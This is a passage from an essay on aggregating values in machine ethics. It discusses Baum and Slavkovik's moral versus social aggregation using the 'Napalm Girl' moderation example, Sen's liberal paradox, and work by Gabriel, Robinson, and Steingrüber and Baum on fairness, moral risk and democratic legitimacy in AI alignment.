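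Designers could record everyone's values on a fixed date so that later killings wouldn't affect the result, but they would still have to choose the date and decide what to do about earlier killings. Other approaches to machine ethics can also be manipulated. Baum notes that someone could influence a machine that maximises happiness by altering how much happiness some beings can feel.

### Weighing features and combining people

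Even with honest participants and a fair list of voters, the group still has to weigh the considerations on each side. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this moral aggregation, which combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as harms, rights and duties, into one evaluation. Social aggregation combines the views of different people. They argue that designers who use social aggregation to avoid moral aggregation only move the task elsewhere, often where it is harder to see.

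Their example is a social media company deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive. It is an important historical document and, in their example, is in the public domain. They mark each consideration as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (0) for each option.

| Consideration | Remove the photo | Keep the photo |
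|---|:---:|:---:|
| It shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | 0 | + |
| It is historically important | − | + |
| Number of favourable marks | 1 | 2 |

If the company counts favourable marks, keeping the photo wins by 2 to 1. It could instead judge each option by its most decisive consideration. Baum and Slavkovik suppose that this is history when judging removal and the child's nakedness when judging keeping the photo. Each option has a negative mark on its decisive consideration, so the two tie. The tie depends on using a different consideration for each option. If history were decisive for both, the company would keep the photo, and if the child's nakedness were decisive for both, the company would remove it.

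The company also needs a rule for deciding which options are permissible. If an option needs at least two favourable marks, keeping the photo is the only permissible option. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

Now suppose the company asks three people. All of them think the child's nakedness counts against keeping the photo. The first thinks both its public-domain status and its historical importance count in favour, the second accepts only its public-domain status, and the third accepts only its historical importance. The company can take a vote on each consideration and then weigh the ones that pass, or let each person weigh the considerations they accept and then take a vote on the verdict.

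| When may the photo stay? | Vote on considerations, then weigh | Weigh individually, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| At least one consideration favours it | Keep | Keep |
| At least two considerations favour it | Keep | Remove |
| No consideration counts against it | Remove | Remove |

The middle row is a discursive dilemma, like the clinic panel's. Two of the three people accept each favourable consideration, but only the first person accepts both. The result therefore depends on the rule for weighing considerations and, in the middle row, on how the company combines people's views.

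The company might try to avoid choosing a weighing rule by counting only people's verdicts. Suppose the three people now agree about every consideration, but each uses a different one of the table's rules.

| Post | Person who needs one in favour | Person who needs two in favour | Person who allows none against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in favour, one against | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep |
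| One in favour, one against | Keep | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| One in favour, none against | Keep | Remove | Keep | Keep |

On these three posts, the majority's verdicts match a rule of keeping a post when the considerations in favour outnumber those against. None of the three people's own rules gives the same verdicts. A machine that learned from the votes could pick up the majority's rule and apply it to millions of posts, even though nobody had argued for it. This is a good reason to accept Baum and Slavkovik's claim that social aggregation relocates moral weighing.

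Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state the moral assumptions behind social aggregation and let people challenge them, not to give up aggregation. They present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, although that group also wants developers to choose their voting rules openly. The two groups differ more over anonymity, which Baum and Slavkovik think can be wrong when someone's identity matters morally.

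### Questions for one person to decide

Some decisions may not belong to the group. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that letting individuals decide even a few matters can conflict with the weak Pareto condition. His example has two people, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

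| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal society lets Prude decide, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd and nobody, Lewd decides, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men rank "Prude" above "Lewd", so the Pareto condition requires society to do the same. The collective ranking is a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

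Sen proved that the problem is general. If a rule accepts every profile, satisfies weak Pareto, and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options, it will produce a cycle on some profiles. The proof doesn't use independence, so giving up that condition, as many people do in response to Arrow's theorem, doesn't prevent the cycles.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights remove some decisions from the group's control rather than rank outcomes, and the group chooses among the options that remain. This reply is especially persuasive when the rankings are moral judgements. Suppose both men sincerely think it would be morally better for Prude to read the book than for Lewd to. They could be right, and it could still be wrong for anyone to make Prude read it, because a collective judgement that he should read it doesn't give the group a right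 to force him. Prude's right to decide also doesn't make his own judgement correct.

Baum and Slavkovik apply Sen's idea to personal devices. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to block nude images. If the phone followed the average view of all its users, it would override her on a matter she could reasonably claim as her own. They add that even in shared systems, some people may deserve a special say, such as a doctor in decisions about who gets treated first.

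It is less clear who should decide about the war photograph. Kim Phúc might claim control over an image of her own body, while readers might claim access to a record of the war. The mother in the medicine example has a strong personal interest in the town's policy, but who gets the last dose isn't her private decision, because other patients need it too. A rule that protects personal decisions works only after someone has decided which decisions are personal, and people disagree about that on moral grounds.

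### Fair principles instead of true ones

A defender of aggregation can accept all this and deny that the aim was to find the moral truth. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so building it into powerful machines would impose their values on others.

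Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers three ways to find fair principles. People might already agree on some, such as basic human rights. They might agree on others if they had to choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, as in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment. Or they could combine their differing views through social choice. Gabriel sees formidable obstacles to having machines aggregate people's values continuously, including Arrow's theorem, but is more hopeful about voting and public discussion. If people have actively endorsed a principle, it can bind them in a way that good arguments alone can't.

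On this reply, an aggregate has to be legitimate, which it can be without being correct. A town can have the authority to adopt a policy that a visitor has good reason to think mistaken. But that legitimacy comes from people's part in making the decision, so a machine that predicts how they would have voted doesn't have it. Gabriel also recognises that people have often accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

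Gabriel and Keeling developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which criticises two popular aims for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think that both give incomplete guidance and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. Presenting the argument at Oxford, Gabriel (2025) proposed aligning AI with the principles that fair processes produce. These principles could vary with the context.

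On this view, someone whose moral position loses still has a claim to fair treatment, which a fair process is supposed to meet. Baum and Slavkovik can reply that designers must still decide what makes a process fair. Gabriel and Keeling needn't deny this, because they are defending a moral view about what people owe one another. Designers who follow them have to reason about fairness but don't have to decide for everyone whether eating meat is wrong, which is a more modest and much more defensible aim than avoiding moral theory.

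### What each side is defending

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) helps explain why critics and defenders of aggregation often talk past each other. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, their beliefs are evidence about a fact, but if one wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel, they need a compromise. When people disagree about morality, it isn't obvious whether they should treat their views as evidence or look for a compromise.

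In one example, Emma thinks she and Fred should give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. Suppose each view has a 50% chance of being correct. Breaking a real obligation would be 100 units bad, and giving the money away needlessly would be 5 units bad.

| Solution | How it treats the disagreement | What Emma and Fred might do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Applies a theory or principle, largely ignoring the details of who thinks what | Donate, if the theory requires it |
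| Compromise | Looks for a fair settlement between them | Donate half |
| Epistemic | Treats their views as evidence of the moral truth | Donate, because the expected harm is 2.5 units instead of 50 |

Seth Baum's main alternative to social choice is to build in a moral view chosen beforehand, which Robinson classifies as a moral solution. She puts Gabriel's proposals about human rights and the veil of ignorance in the same group, because they can ignore what people actually think about the case at hand. She classifies social choice as a compromise, although anyone who trusts majorities because of Condorcet's jury theorem is using votes as evidence of the correct answer.

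Which objections matter depends on whether a vote is meant as evidence of what is right or as a fair way to settle a dispute. Voters' shared upbringing weakens the vote as evidence but doesn't by itself make it unfair. Leaving out the people a policy will harm makes the vote unfair, even if the verdict is right. Majorities that accepted slavery failed in both ways, since they were wrong and enslaved people had no vote.

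People can also disagree about which kind of solution to use. Robinson imagines a machine that has to settle a dispute about compulsory seatbelts. If people disagree about whether to compromise, the machine could treat their views on that question as evidence, but some of them might object to that too. Its designers have to choose a starting point without complete agreement or certainty. She calls such decisions "morally risky design choices" and argues that every approach requires them.

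She advises designers to choose the design with the least moral risk, meaning the least danger of getting things morally wrong. Which design that is depends partly on the quality of the information. A machine that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases could be riskier than one that drew on the work of moral philosophers, but with better information about the public it could be less risky. The advice is sensible, but designers can't estimate how bad a mistake would be without a moral view, so it doesn't let them avoid the disagreement either.

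### How far does a democratic justification reach?

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the public has a better claim than moral experts to decide how AI behaves. If we knew which principles were correct, that knowledge would justify using them. We don't, which leaves a gap in the justification that supporters of democracy hope public consent can fill.

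Steingrüber and Kevin Baum think the most promising argument for democracy is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because the experts who set its principles consider meat wrong. Nobody has coerced a customer who disagrees if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, even though she seems to be living under somebody else's morality. She would have a much stronger complaint if nearly all shopping went through that one assistant.

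Supporters of democracy have to show that an AI's principles can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic decision would justify it, and that experts could neither prevent it nor justify it in another way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. For instance, supporters of democracy start from moral uncertainty, but they need some confidence in a moral claim to say that coercion is wrong. They can reply that we are surer of some moral claims than others, which seems right.

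The third step has two further problems. First, a democratic procedure assumes that votes should be free and equal. Somebody could reasonably reject that assumption, and a vote that relies on it can't justify it. Second, people with very different values may agree on too little. Everyone might accept that a platform should protect children and preserve history, but that doesn't settle what it should do with the war photograph. If the designers add detailed rules to fill the gap, they may coerce people after all.

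Experts could let customers choose between AIs with different principles, or use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness. But a choice of AIs protects customers better than it protects anyone else. A pedestrian can't opt out of the principles a stranger's car follows, and Kim Phúc can't escape a platform's decision about her photograph by using a different platform. People in their position still have a strong claim to a say in such decisions.

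In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI do not give controversial outputs enough moral evidence or political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting principles into a machine, regardless of who chose them. The distinction between choosing principles and implementing them is useful but not sharp, because a technical decision can change the principles a chatbot ends up following. The petty cash example showed that replacing split votes with majority verdicts before training can reverse the chatbot's advice.

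Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them. For example, the public could name the considerations that matter, and experts could add ones the public missed or veto ones they think irrelevant. In the photograph case, the public might name the historical record and the child's dignity, and an expert might add the living woman's privacy. The public can still give an added consideration little weight, but a veto can remove the one that most people think decisive. Experts would therefore need a better justification for a veto than their uncertain claim to know more about morality.
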